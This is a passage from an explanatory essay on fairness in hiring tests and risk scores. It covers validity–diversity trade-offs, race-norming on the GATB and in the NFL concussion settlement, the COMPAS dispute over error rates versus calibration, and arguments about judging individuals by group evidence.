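where D = √( w² + (1 − w)² + 0.6w(1 − w) ). The last column of the table gives the impact ratio if the employer sets a mark that the top 20 percent of group A reach.

| Weight on test / interview | Validity | d | Impact ratio for group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| 50 / 50 | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.26 |
| 36 / 64 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
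| 20 / 80 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| 0 / 100 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

Equal weights are a worse choice here than 20/80, which has the same validity and a much smaller gap. Validity peaks at 36/64. From there to the interview alone, the employer can narrow the gap only by giving up some validity. Those weightings form the Pareto curve, the set of options where neither validity nor the gap can be improved without worsening the other. The calculation rules out weightings off the curve, but the employer still has to decide how much validity to give up for a smaller gap.

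In *Insights From an Updated Personnel Selection Meta-Analytic Matrix*, Berry and colleagues (2024) re-examined the trade-off between validity and adverse impact using the new, lower validity estimates for ability tests. They combined data on ability tests, structured interviews, biodata, conscientiousness tests, integrity tests and situational judgement tests (which ask applicants how they would handle a situation at work). Leaving out the ability tests generally had little or no effect on validity and substantially reduced adverse impact. In an example that Berry and his co-authors published in 2023 using the same six methods, giving ability a weight of zero cut the validity of the whole combination from 0.66 to 0.46 under the old estimates, but only from 0.61 to 0.56 under the new ones.

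Berry and colleagues found that reaching an impact ratio of 0.8 still means giving up some validity, though less than psychologists used to think. In the table, even using the interview alone gives a ratio below 0.8. Interviews are also expensive, and a company with 10,000 applicants can't interview them all, so it may keep a cheap test as a first screen for reasons unrelated to validity.

Weights that perform best in one sample partly fit chance features of that sample, so the gap among new applicants may be wider than the employer expected. *Diversity Shrinkage* (Song, Wee and Newman, 2017) therefore tested Pareto weights on new samples, and an employer should do the same before relying on them.

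Olenick and Somaraju (2023) argue in *On the undervaluing of diversity in the validity–diversity tradeoff consideration* that the standard Pareto method also omits the effects of diversity on teams. It adds up the predicted performance of individuals, but a varied team may solve complex problems better than its members' separate scores suggest. If so, the method overstates how much performance an employer gives up by increasing diversity. They acknowledge that these effects are complex and change over time, and they give no figure that an employer could use in the calculation. The objection applies more strongly to a design team than to supermarket cashiers.

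All applicants face the same weights, but the employer chooses those weights with the groups' results in mind. Rupp, Song and Strah (2020), in *Addressing the so-called validity–diversity trade-off*, identify where this practice might face challenges in court and propose defences.

### Other questions

An employer can also look for an ability test with a smaller gap. *Reducing Black–White Racial Differences on Intelligence Tests Used in Hiring* (Goldstein, Yusko and colleagues, 2023) describes a test built around unfamiliar puzzles, with diagrams and made-up words, so that vocabulary and school mathematics would help less. Test-takers had about a minute per question, to reduce time pressure. The test correlated at 0.63 and 0.64 with two established intelligence tests, and its uncorrected correlation with supervisors' ratings averaged 0.33 across 16 earlier studies. The gap between Black and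 White test-takers was usually a quarter to a half of a standard deviation.

The test's unreliability would shrink the measured gap only slightly. A 25-question version had a reliability of 0.79, which would reduce a true gap of 1.0 to about 0.89. A bigger worry is that the test's designers ran the studies themselves and that some participants already had the job. One study tested 153 serving police officers without recording their race. Serving officers have already passed a selection process, so the gap among them may be smaller than among applicants.

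Choosing test questions with smaller racial gaps has worked less well. The Golden Rule Insurance Company sued Illinois and the maker of the state's licensing exam for insurance agents on behalf of five Black candidates who had failed. Under the settlement, the exam's makers had to prefer questions that at least 40 percent of candidates answered correctly and on which the success rates of Black and White candidates differed by no more than about 15 percentage points. The National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting* (1989) reports that this narrowed the gap in scores only modestly.

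The two rules worked against each other. With a d of 0.5, the gap is 19 points on a question that 50 percent of group A answer correctly, 8 points on one that 95 percent answer correctly, and 3 points on one that 5 percent answer correctly. Very easy and very hard questions therefore have the smallest gaps, but the 40 percent rule excluded the hard ones. A test made up mostly of easy questions is also poor at identifying the strongest candidates.

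### Pass marks and score bands

Lowering the pass mark raises the impact ratio, but it may let through more people than there are places. If the employer then chooses among them by drawing lots, it loses much of the information in the scores. When the National Academies compared selection methods for a government employment service, ranking people strictly by score gave a correlation of 0.22 with job performance, while a pass mark followed by a random draw gave 0.13 or less. The draw also did not raise minority referrals by much.

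Score bands are a compromise. The employer treats everyone within a certain distance of the top score as tied, on the ground that measurement error could explain the difference. A common width is

band = 1.96 × √2 × standard error of measurement

For a test with a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.8, the standard error is 4.5 and the band is about 12 points wide. Suppose 200 people from group A, averaging 50, and 200 from group B, averaging 45, apply for six jobs. Hiring strictly by rank means taking roughly everyone above 70, which gives an impact ratio of about 0.27. If the best applicant scored 78, the band runs down to 66 and contains about 15 people. Drawing six of them at random raises the ratio to about 0.33.

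So the band alone does not help group B much. It helps more if the employer breaks ties with a measure that has a smaller gap between the groups, such as an interview. Breaking ties by race would be disparate treatment.

The reasoning behind bands is also weak, because a difference that might be due to chance is still evidence about who is better. With a validity of 0.31, an applicant who scores 78 will outperform one who scores 66 about 61 percent of the time. The band treats scores of 66 and 78 as equal but separates 65 from 66.

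### Constraints during training

A developer training a model normally looks for the settings that make its predictions most accurate. To debias the model during training, the developer adds a penalty for unequal results and minimises

prediction error + λ × gap between the groups' selection rates

Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary training, and a larger λ reduces the gap at some loss of accuracy. The developer needs to know people's race or sex to calculate the penalty, but the finished model does not use them. Pymetrics trained its models under a similar constraint, but for some positions the gaps reappeared among real applicants.

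A model that does not have access to group membership can narrow the gap only through features that are more common in one group. If members of group B went to evening college more often, the model may start to favour it. That also helps members of group A who went to evening college, but not members of group B who didn't. *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty* (Reich, 2021) cites theoretical work finding that it is better to make the most accurate predictions first and deal with fairness afterwards.

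Many developers only delete the group labels. Reich tested this on US survey data, using people's assets, debts and income to predict whether they would pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills two years later. The model did not use education. At every cut-off, it still approved people with no more than a high school education less often than people with more education, even among those who went on to pay their bills.

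The three financial facts act as proxies, because they differ between the groups on average and also help to predict payment. No single one of them has to reveal a person's education. Reich shows that when predictions are uncertain, the scores of people with the same true ability to pay bunch towards their own group's average:

expected score = γ × true ability + (1 − γ) × group average

Here γ is the share of the variation in ability that the score captures. Suppose γ is 0.5, the groups' average abilities are 0 and −1, and one applicant from each group has a true ability of 1. Their expected scores are 0.5 and 0. Deleting more data lowers γ and widens the gap between those scores.

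Reich proposes collecting more data about the lower-scoring group. If γ rises to 0.8 for that group alone, its applicant's expected score becomes 0.6. Reich calls this "affirmative information" and finds that with a strict cut-off it can raise the approval rate of creditworthy people in the group, as affirmative action does, and also increase the lender's return. But better data spreads the group's scores in both directions, so if the cut-off is below the group's average, fewer of its members will pass, although the lender will make fewer mistakes about them. The data also costs money, and applicants have to agree to provide it.

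### Separate norms on the General Aptitude Test Battery

The most direct way to remove a gap between groups is to compare each person only with members of their own group. The US Employment Service did this in the 1980s with the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), which state job offices used to decide whom to send to employers. Gottfredson (1994), in *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming*, a critical history, says that the service had concluded by 1980 that the test predicted performance in virtually all jobs. Black test-takers scored about one standard deviation below White test-takers, and Hispanic test-takers about half a standard deviation below. The service feared that these gaps would deter employers from using the test.

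Its answer was within-group scoring, or race-norming. Staff converted each raw score into a percentile within the applicant's own group (Black, Hispanic or "other") and referred applicants to employers in order of percentile. For many skilled jobs, a raw score of 300 put a Black applicant at the 79th percentile, a Hispanic applicant at the 62nd and anyone else at the 38th. In another family of jobs, a Black applicant with a raw score of 283 and a White applicant with 327 were both placed at the 70th percentile. Employers saw the percentile but not the applicant's group or the size of the adjustment. Nobody told applicants that the norms differed, which the National Academies called deceptive.

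The Justice Department threatened to sue the service for discriminating against White applicants. In 1986 the two agreed that the service would stop expanding the system until a committee of the National Academy of Sciences had reviewed it. The committee's 1989 report estimated the GATB's validity at about 0.30. It illustrated the dispute over fairness with the test scores and supervisor ratings of 91 White and 45 Black carpenters.

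| | White carpenters | Black carpenters |
|---|---|---|
| Good workers who failed the test | 11 of 71 (15%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| Poor workers who passed the test | 9 of 20 (45%) | 5 of 29 (17%) |
| People who failed the test but did good work | 11 of 22 (50%) | 8 of 32 (25%) |
| People who passed the test but did poor work | 9 of 69 (13%) | 5 of 13 (38%) |

The upper two rows suggest that the test was unfair to Black carpenters, because good Black carpenters were much more likely to fail than good White ones, whereas the lower two suggest that it was unfair to White carpenters, because White carpenters who failed were more likely to be good at the job than Black carpenters who failed. The samples are small and the results depend on the supervisors' ratings, but the small samples don't explain the conflict. When groups' averages differ and a test predicts imperfectly, no scoring method can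 satisfy both standards.

The committee thought that the burden of the test's errors should not fall more heavily on groups already harmed by discrimination, so it recommended keeping the adjustments. It also described a version that depends on validity. If two groups differ by m on the test and one line predicts performance for both, they differ by only r × m in performance. Equally good workers from the two groups then differ on the test by

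(1 − r²) × m

and the adjustment adds this amount to the lower group's scores. With r at 0.3 and m at one standard deviation, that is 0.91, nearly the whole gap. With a perfect test it would be zero.

The committee estimated the loss from within-group scoring, assuming a validity of 0.2 and a gap of 0.9 standard deviations between the groups' average scores. If the job offices referred 20 percent of majority applicants in order of raw score, they would refer only 4 percent of minority applicants. With within-group scores they would refer 20 percent of both, and the correlation between scores and performance would fall from 0.22 to 0.20. An employer's gain from testing is proportional to that correlation, so the employer would lose about a tenth of the gain. If the test overpredicted the performance of Black workers, the correlation would fall from 0.23 to 0.18. The committee considered such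 losses trivial for an employer seeing three candidates per job, but larger for one seeing ten or twenty.

The committee wanted employers to receive a second score, the chance that the applicant would be an above-average worker. At a validity of 0.3, someone at the 16th percentile of all test-takers has a 38 percent chance, and someone at the 84th has a 62 percent chance. Employers who saw those figures would be less likely to treat a low percentile as proof that a person could not do the job.

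Gottfredson objects that the committee presented a political preference as science. By the committee's standard of fairness, every unbiased but imperfect test is unfair whenever groups differ in their average scores. She also argues that the remedy fits the problem badly, because the test's errors hurt low scorers of every race, while the adjustment goes to all Black and Hispanic applicants and nobody else. Higher scorers in those groups benefit most often, because the job offices still refer people from the top score down.

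The point about who benefits is a good one, because an able White applicant with a low score loses out in the same way as an able Black applicant with that score but gets no help from separate norms. Gottfredson also argues that the committee made the test look weaker than it was, partly by not correcting for range restriction. That criticism is much less convincing now that the estimated validity of ability tests in general has been revised to 0.31.

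The Civil Rights Act of 1991, which Congress passed with support from both parties, bars employers from adjusting scores, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering the results of employment tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin (U.S. Code, *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, 2011). The ban also covers the committee's validity-based version. It does not cover age or disability, and it applies only to employment.

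### Separate norms in the NFL concussion settlement

Neuropsychologists were adopting race norms in medicine while Congress was banning them in hiring. *Neuropsychological test performance of former American football players* traces their use in training and practice to at least the 1990s, and says that clinicians treated race as a proxy for social and economic factors that affect test scores. The norms later helped determine which retired players received money from the National Football League (NFL) under its settlement of about $1 billion for brain injuries.

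To qualify for a dementia award, a player had to show that his abilities had declined. Few players had a test result from before their careers, so the scoring compared them with a norm for healthy people, and the norm for Black people was lower. To illustrate the principle with invented numbers, suppose the healthy average is 50 for White men and 45 for Black men, the standard deviation is 10, and a man counts as impaired if he scores more than one standard deviation below his group's average. A White retired player who scores 38 is 1.2 standard deviations below his group's average and qualifies, but a Black player with the same score is 0.7 below his group's average and does not.

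If two players both scored 50 before they ever played, the White player would qualify after losing more than 10 points, but the Black player would have to lose more than 15. The scoring treated each man as if he had started at his group's average. Even if the lower average for Black men were accurate, it would not justify this difference, because about 31 percent of healthy Black men would still score 50 or more.

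In 2020, two retired players, Kevin Henry and Najeh Davenport, sued over the use of race norms in the NFL concussion settlement. The Associated Press' *Judge approves fix to stem race bias in NFL concussion deal* (2022) reports that the judge dismissed their suit but ordered the parties to the settlement to address the problem. In 2021 the parties agreed to stop using race norms and to review past claims, according to Good Morning America's *NFL, former players reach agreement to end race-norming in concussion settlement program*. The judge approved the changes in March 2022. They were expected to cost $100 million or more. More than 60 percent of living retired players were Black.

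The administrators then rescored the tests of nearly 650 men who had met all the other criteria, including evidence that their daily lives were significantly impaired. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *More Black NFL retirees win dementia cases in rescored tests* (2022) reports that 51 qualified for dementia awards, which averaged $500,000 or more. Nearly 250 others showed signs of early dementia and could get up to $35,000 in testing and treatment. The norm alone had therefore kept almost half of the men from these benefits. Thousands of other Black retirees could ask for new tests, but advocates feared that many of them, especially those who lived alone and had memory problems, would never hear that they could.

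The norms had a sensible purpose in the clinic. With a single norm of 50, the rule in the example would label 16 percent of healthy White men and 31 percent of healthy Black men as impaired. *The Misguided Veneration of Averageness in Clinical Neuroscience* argues for comparing patients with people of similar background, because an ordinary score can otherwise lead to a wrong diagnosis. A doctor using race norms can also talk to the family, order a scan and override the number. The settlement applied the formula to claims for money, a use the formula's developers had never intended.

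Race is also a crude stand-in for schooling, income and health. Katherine Possin, a neuropsychologist at the University of California, San Francisco, proposed using factors related to brain health instead (Leigh 2020, *‘Race Norming’ Blamed for Denying Payouts to Ex-NFL Players With Dementia*). The American Academy of Clinical Neuropsychology later backed new tests that do not use race as a proxy. It acknowledged that the existing norms came from limited and inconsistent samples of minority populations (My Central Oregon, *Neuropsychologists call for elimination of race-norming in clinical tests*).

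The Employment Service and the NFL settlement used nearly the same calculation. Both scored people by their distance from the average of their own racial group, which raised the relative standing of Black test-takers. This brought Black applicants more job referrals because the Employment Service favored high scores, but it cost Black players money because the settlement paid only those with low enough scores. Anyone who proposes separate norms therefore has to say whether a high score helps or hurts the person tested.

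The two adjustments also rested on different claims about individuals. The Academy's committee argued that the test missed too much of what makes a good worker, and that this harmed the lower-scoring group more. It did not claim that a Black applicant with a raw score of 283 had the same ability as a White applicant with 327. The settlement's formula did require assuming that each man had started from a lower level, and it used the group's average instead of evidence about him. His school record, earlier work or an old test result could have shown otherwise.

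## Using a risk score on a person: error rates, calibration and the objection to group evidence

Unlike tests with separate norms for each race, the risk score COMPAS leaves race out, so people who give the same answers get the same score. Critics have nevertheless accused it of racial bias since 2016. Much of the argument has been about what "bias" means when a score is imperfect and one group has the predicted outcome more often than another.

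### COMPAS in Broward County

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. According to *Machine Bias*, an investigation by the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, the scores come from 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. The factors include education and employment. Northpointe (now Equivant), the company behind COMPAS, kept the exact calculation secret, so defendants could not see what had determined their scores.

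A defendant gets a score from 1 to 10 for the risk of reoffending, and separate scores for violence and for missing court. Northpointe calls 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The political theorist Lippert-Rasmussen points out in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that these scores are ranks, so an 8 means that the person is riskier than most other offenders, but not necessarily that he is likely to reoffend.

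ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, assessed in 2013 and 2014, and searched public records for later arrests (*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*). It counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a hearing. The main comparison covers 7,214 people and groups medium and high scores together as "higher risk".

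| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Had a new arrest | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Higher risk, among those with no new arrest | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Low risk, among those with a new arrest | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| New arrest, among those rated higher risk | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |
| New arrest, among those rated low risk | 532 of 1,522 (35%) | 461 of 1,600 (29%) |

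ProPublica concluded that COMPAS's errors worked against Black defendants. Among defendants who had no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a higher-risk rating. Among those who did have a new arrest, white defendants were much more likely than Black ones to have a low rating.

Northpointe replied that a rating meant about the same thing for both groups, since 63 percent of the Black defendants and 59 percent of the white defendants rated higher risk were arrested again. If anything, the ratings slightly understated the risk of arrest for Black defendants. ProPublica answered that the score might look good to the judges who used it but very different to defendants wrongly classified as future criminals.

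In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), Matias Barenstein reported a mistake in the data. ProPublica had dropped people with less than two years of follow-up only if they had no new arrest. This raised the overall share with a new arrest from 36.2 to 45.1 percent and distorted the last two rows of the table. The false positive and false negative rates barely changed, so ProPublica's main finding still held. Each rate is calculated among people with the same outcome, so keeping too many people with a new arrest does not affect the share of the others who had a higher-risk rating.

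### Why both calculations can be right

Four quantities describe how a yes-or-no rating works in one group:

- p is the base rate, here the share of the group that has a new arrest.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated higher risk who have a new arrest.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people with a new arrest who had a low rating.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people with no new arrest who had a higher-risk rating.

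In a group of N people, pN have a new arrest, and pN × (1 − FNR) of them had a higher-risk rating. For every PPV correct higher-risk ratings there are 1 − PPV wrong ones, so the number of wrong ones is pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV) / PPV. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who have no new arrest gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose that a risk score has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people. In the group with a base rate of 0.5, 500 people are rearrested, and 300 of them had a higher-risk rating. With a PPV of 0.6, those 300 are 60 percent of everyone with that rating, so another 200 people had the rating but were not rearrested. They are 40 percent of the 500 people who were not rearrested. In the group with a base rate of 0.3, 180 of the 300 people who are rearrested had a higher-risk rating. Another 120 people had the rating but were not rearrested,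 and they are 17 percent of the 700 people who were not rearrested.

The rating is equally reliable in both groups and identifies the same share of future arrests. But among people who are not arrested again, those in the group with the higher base rate are more than twice as likely to get a bad rating.

Equal error rates would also have left COMPAS open to a charge of unfairness. If white defendants in Broward County had faced the same false positive and false negative rates as Black defendants, only 51 percent of the white defendants rated higher risk would have had a new arrest, compared with 63 percent of the Black defendants with that rating. White defendants could then have complained that the county was locking them up on weaker evidence.

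Alexandra Chouldechova (2017) used this relation to prove that when base rates differ, an imperfect rating with equal predictive values cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. Such a score is calibrated if, in every group, about 30 percent of the people given a risk of 30 percent have the outcome, and likewise for other levels of risk. They showed that when base rates differ, an imperfect calibrated score cannot have both the same average in the two groups among people who go on to have the outcome and the same average in the two groups among people who do not.

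The proof takes a few lines. Let x be the average score of people who have the outcome and y the average score of people who do not. Calibration makes the average score of the whole group equal to its base rate, so

p × x + (1 − p) × y = p, which gives y / (1 − x) = p / (1 − p)

If x and y are the same in both groups, the left side of the second equation is the same, so the base rates must be equal too. The only exception is a perfect score, with x = 1 and y = 0. Patty and Penn (2023), in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, describe how these results turned a dispute about one product into a general problem. The proofs don't depend on a computer, so they also apply to a judge's own estimates. The test results of the White and Black carpenters showed the same conflict.

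Patty and Penn also mention a partial solution by Reich and Vijaykumar. If the data on both groups are good enough, a developer can keep the underlying scores calibrated and still make yes-or-no decisions with equal error rates. Those decisions will then have unequal predictive values, as the formula requires.

Better prediction narrows the gap in false positive rates without favouring either side. If the PPV in the example rises to 0.8 and the FNR falls to 0.2, the false positive rates fall from 40 and 17 percent to 20 and 9 percent. This gives a court reason to ask whether a more accurate instrument exists before deciding which inequality to accept.

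### Arrests and offences

All these figures count arrests, and a person can offend without being caught. Suppose 400 people in each of two groups of 1,000 commit a new offence, and the police arrest 60 percent of the offenders in one group and 40 percent in the other. The arrest rates are then 24 and 16 percent. A score that is perfectly calibrated for arrests will be 50 percent higher on average for the more heavily policed group, although both groups offend at the same rate. Checking the score against later arrests will seem to confirm it, because those arrests reflect the same difference in policing.

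Critics of fairness constraints say that they make a risk score less accurate, so courts release more people who go on to commit crimes. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) reply that the constraints make the score less accurate at predicting arrests, which is not the same as predicting crime. If arrests overstate the risk of Black defendants, a constraint that lowers their scores may correct an error.

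Their clearest evidence of biased arrests is about drugs. In survey data they cite, Black people make up 12.5 percent of illegal drug users, but they account for 29 percent of drug arrests. Black and white people are about equally likely to use marijuana illegally, but police arrest Black people for possession about twice as often.

The case is weaker for violent crime. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say that, after controlling for poverty, neighbourhood and policing, the data do not support the idea that Black people commit more violent crime. But a judge has to estimate what a defendant will do in his actual circumstances. If poverty raises the risk of violence and one group is poorer, the groups' rates will differ even if race itself has no effect.

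They also estimate that Black people get risk scores 12 to 19 percent higher than otherwise similar people. This estimate depends heavily on which characteristics are controlled for. The paper says it controls for criminal history, but its listed variables include age, sex, marital status, custody and legal status, and no count of earlier arrests or convictions. ProPublica controlled for the number of earlier offences, along with age, sex and later arrests, and found Black defendants 45 percent more likely to get a higher-risk rating.

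Cofone and Khern-am-nuai tested the effect of adding fairness constraints to an ordinary risk model. When the model had to rate equal shares of each group low risk, its accuracy fell from 76 to 53 percent for Black people and from 82 to 78 percent for everyone else. They also compared the ratings with later arrests for 1,244 people. The original model had rated 35 percent of the Black people and 13 percent of the others high risk, while the constrained model rated about 2 percent and 1 percent high risk. Of the 441 people who were arrested again, the original model had rated 210 high risk and the constrained model only 20. The constraint made the groups' ratings nearly equal by putting almost nobody in the high-risk category. A court could get much the same result by not using the model and releasing everyone.

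Constraining the error rates gave a more useful result. Wrong high-risk ratings fell from 141 to 39, while the number of people rated low risk who had a new arrest rose from 151 to 261, so total errors hardly changed (292 to 300). The share of people wrongly rated high risk fell from 27 to 8 percent among Black people and from 10 to 3 percent among others, which narrowed the gap between the two groups. A court that thinks an unnecessary detention is worse than a missed arrest for a minor offence could reasonably prefer the constrained model, though it might get much of the same benefit by raising the cut-off for everybody.

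The paper shows that accuracy in predicting arrests is a poor measure of how much a fairness constraint harms the public, but not that such constraints are always harmless. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say that a constraint does not reduce safety if it corrects by no more than the amount of bias in the arrests, and they accept that it could correct by too much. Nobody has a reliable measure of that bias for the offences that worry judges most.

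A court or agency can still respond to the problem by asking for a score that predicts serious offences, although these are rarer and therefore harder to predict. ProPublica found that only 20 percent of the people whom COMPAS marked as likely to commit a violent crime did so within two years. The court or agency can also leave out facts that predict arrest better than they predict crime. Neighbourhood is one example, from work by Michael Zanger-Tishler, Julian Nyarko and Sharad Goel that Cofone and Khern-am-nuai quote. Someone who lives in a heavily policed area is more likely to be arrested again, so using his address improves the forecast of arrests but worsens the forecast of his behaviour.

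### Which equality a defendant can demand

Since a score cannot have both kinds of equality, a court has to know which one fairness requires. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, argues that a fair procedure requires only equal predictive values. A false positive rate describes people who will not reoffend, and nobody knows who they are when the judge decides, but the judge does know the rating. In Broward County, a higher-risk rating was wrong for 37 percent of the Black defendants and 41 percent of the white defendants who received it. Hinsch holds that a sound estimate must use all the available evidence, including the rating. He also worries that if regulators accept either measure, developers will choose whichever suits their business.

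Hinsch treats unequal false positive rates as part of a separate question, whether a practice's burdens are fairly distributed. By that standard, a procedure can treat every person correctly and still be unjust, for example if it keeps adding to the disadvantages of people with the fewest resources.

But equal predictive values would not be enough. Suppose a county scored defendants by race alone, giving every Black defendant a risk of 51 percent and every white defendant a risk of 39 percent. The score would be perfectly calibrated but would ignore each defendant's own record. Hinsch also requires reasonably good predictions, which would rule this out, but he does not say how good they must be.

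Lippert-Rasmussen argues that calibration is not necessary either. He imagines 500 men and 500 women who apply for a job. Because past discrimination kept women from gaining experience, 180 of the men but only 20 of the women are qualified. The hiring committee correctly judges 90 percent of qualified applicants and 90 percent of unqualified applicants, whatever their sex. It approves 194 men, of whom 162 are qualified (84 percent), and 66 women, of whom 18 are qualified (27 percent). Its approvals are therefore not calibrated across the sexes, yet an audit that changed only the name on an application would find no bias, and few people would say that the committee was unfair to men.

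If that is right, he says, defenders of COMPAS need to explain why calibration matters in court but not in hiring. He considers several explanations and finds none convincing: only the court decision uses an algorithm, punishment harms people while a job benefits them, applicants offer their evidence freely, and courts belong to the state. Because preventing crime also matters, he does not conclude that judges should read the same score differently for Black and white defendants.

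Lippert-Rasmussen also considers the philosopher Robert Long's argument that unequal false positive rates give nobody a complaint, because COMPAS would have given a Black defendant the same score if he had been white and had answered the questions the same way. Lippert-Rasmussen accepts this but shows that the argument works equally well against calibration. An unqualified man whom the committee turned down would have had the same 10 percent chance of a lucky approval if he had been a woman.

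In both the court case and the hiring case, everyone with the same evidence gets the same verdict. That is a reasonable minimum, but it can still do harm, as the figures for women in Broward County show. Among people with high scores, 61.2 percent of the men and 47.5 percent of the women were arrested again within two years. A woman jailed because "high risk" was taken to mean a 61 percent chance of a new arrest could object that the figure was wrong for women. Her complaint is stronger than that of the rejected man in the hiring example, because the number was the reason for holding her. The remedy would be to take her sex into account. Northpointe made a version of COMPAS for women, but the county did not use it.

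In Patty and Penn's account, equal error rates mean that people who know how they will behave, but have not yet been rated, have no reason to wish they belonged to the other group. Equal predictive values mean they have no reason to wish this after being rated. The comparison before the rating matters most where people can respond to the system, as when taxpayers decide whether to cheat. COMPAS rates people before they do or do not reoffend, so its error rates give them little to respond to.

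*On prediction-modelers and decision-makers* (Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz, 2024) argues that a prediction is neither fair nor unfair until somebody acts on it. If judges use a COMPAS score to offer places in a drug treatment programme, a defendant wrongly rated high-risk loses some time. If they use it to refuse bail, he can lose his job. Scantamburlo and colleagues therefore argue that the people who build the model should give the user a sound prediction and the information needed to judge its fairness, which for a risk score would include the error rates in each group. The user decides what to do with the score and is responsible for the result. A court that buys a score without knowing its false positive rates at the chosen cut-off cannot judge whether its decisions are fair.

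### The objection to judging people by their group

A defendant may object to any of these scores, however fair, because he is being judged by what other people did. The statistical form of this objection, that margins of error make a score meaningless for one person, fails for the reasons given earlier. The moral form is that people have a right to be treated as individuals.

In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer gave the best-known reply to the objection against group evidence. He argued that all judgement of people rests on generalisations, even when it seems individual. A judge who refuses bail because of the defendant's three earlier convictions relies on the fact that people with convictions reoffend more often. An employer who trusts a good interview assumes that people who interview well tend to work well. If using generalisations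 were wrong in itself, every decision about a person would be wrong.

This is a good answer to the broadest version of the objection, but it does not make every generalisation acceptable. Schauer thought there could be reasons not to use race even where it predicts something, partly because people tend to give it too much weight. On his argument, decision makers should check that a generalisation is true, and then whether a more precise one is reasonably practical. The fire service that excluded all women failed on the second point, because it could have tested each applicant's fitness.

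Lippert-Rasmussen's 2011 version of the right to individual treatment fits with Schauer's point. It holds that a decision maker treats someone as an individual by using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, whether or not it is statistical. A judge can use a risk score without violating this right, but violates it by reading only the score when the file also contains a letter from the defendant's employer. The scoring in the NFL settlement would fail this test because it used a racial average instead of evidence about the player.

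A decision maker who must use all relevant information may have to use race and sex, which are sometimes relevant. This requirement also favours collecting ever more data about people, who may have good reason to refuse. Someone who accepts this account of the right therefore needs a separate reason, such as privacy or the history of discrimination, for leaving some facts out.

Benjamin Eidelson, another legal scholar, connects the right to be treated as an individual with people's control over their own lives. In his view, respecting it means giving reasonable weight to evidence of the choices by which people have shaped their lives, and not treating their future choices as already settled. This explains why some questions seem worse than others even if they predict equally well. A conviction is at least partly something the defendant did, but the COMPAS questionnaire also asked whether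 a parent had ever been in jail, which the defendant did not choose. The EU's ban on predicting crime from personality alone reflects a similar concern.

Eidelson's test is harder to apply to age, which nobody chooses. In ProPublica's analysis, age was the strongest predictor of a higher-risk score, and defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely to get one as middle-aged defendants with similar records. But a score without age would lean more on the number of earlier arrests, which older people have had longer to accumulate, and would overstate the risk of a man of 55 who last offended at 30. Under Eidelson's argument, a judge may use age but must also look for what a young defendant has done with his life and give that some weight against the score.

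Hinsch argues that discrimination is wrong because of the unreasonable burden it places on people, mostly through the combined effect of many similar decisions, and not because of the characteristic used. A woman rejected by one prejudiced employer can find work elsewhere unless nearly every other employer rejects her too. He discusses an ambitious woman whom an employer passes over because women leave such careers more often than men. He thinks an estimate based only on her sex is unfair because it uses too little information. If the employer also considers the other facts about her, such as her education, age and record, and her sex still counts against her, he thinks the procedure can be fair.

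Hinsch's account is useful for risk scores and hiring software, which can repeat the same judgement at every court or company that uses them. It is less convincing about a single employer. Most people would say that a woman rejected only for her sex has suffered discrimination, even if she gets a better offer the next day. His argument implies that an agency should find out who else uses the same score, and how much more a wrong refusal harms poor people than people with savings.

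### Formulas and unaided judgement

Psychologists have long compared statistical rules with the unaided judgement that courts would otherwise rely on. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies in which experts and simple rules predicted the same outcomes, such as success in training or a return to prison. The rules did at least as well as the experts in nearly all of them.

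William Grove and colleagues (2000) compared statistical prediction with human judgement in 136 studies from medicine, psychology and other fields. Statistical prediction was about 10 percent more accurate on average. Depending on how they counted, it was substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, and human judgement was substantially better in 6 to 16 percent. In the rest there was little difference. Human experts did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person, which is a reason to doubt that a personal hearing would fix the problems with group evidence.

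One reason for the difference is that a formula gives an earlier conviction the same weight every time, and most people do not. But a formula can leave out a decisive fact. Meehl's example was a man who goes to the cinema every week. A formula will predict that he will go this week too, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg will predict otherwise. Experts should therefore overrule a formula when they know such a fact, but people think they have found one too often, and overrule good formulas for poor reasons.

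COMPAS has only a small advantage over people. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai put its accuracy at around 65 percent, about the same as that of people with no expertise in criminal justice. The comparison comes from Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018), who asked online volunteers to predict new arrests from short descriptions of Broward County defendants. Dressel and Farid also matched COMPAS's accuracy with a formula that used only age and number of earlier convictions.

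Unlike judges, the volunteers learned after each answer whether it was right. When Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues (2020) removed that feedback, people did worse than the algorithms. All these comparisons also treat arrests as the correct answer, so if police arrest one group too readily, a person who correctly allowed for this would get a lower score.

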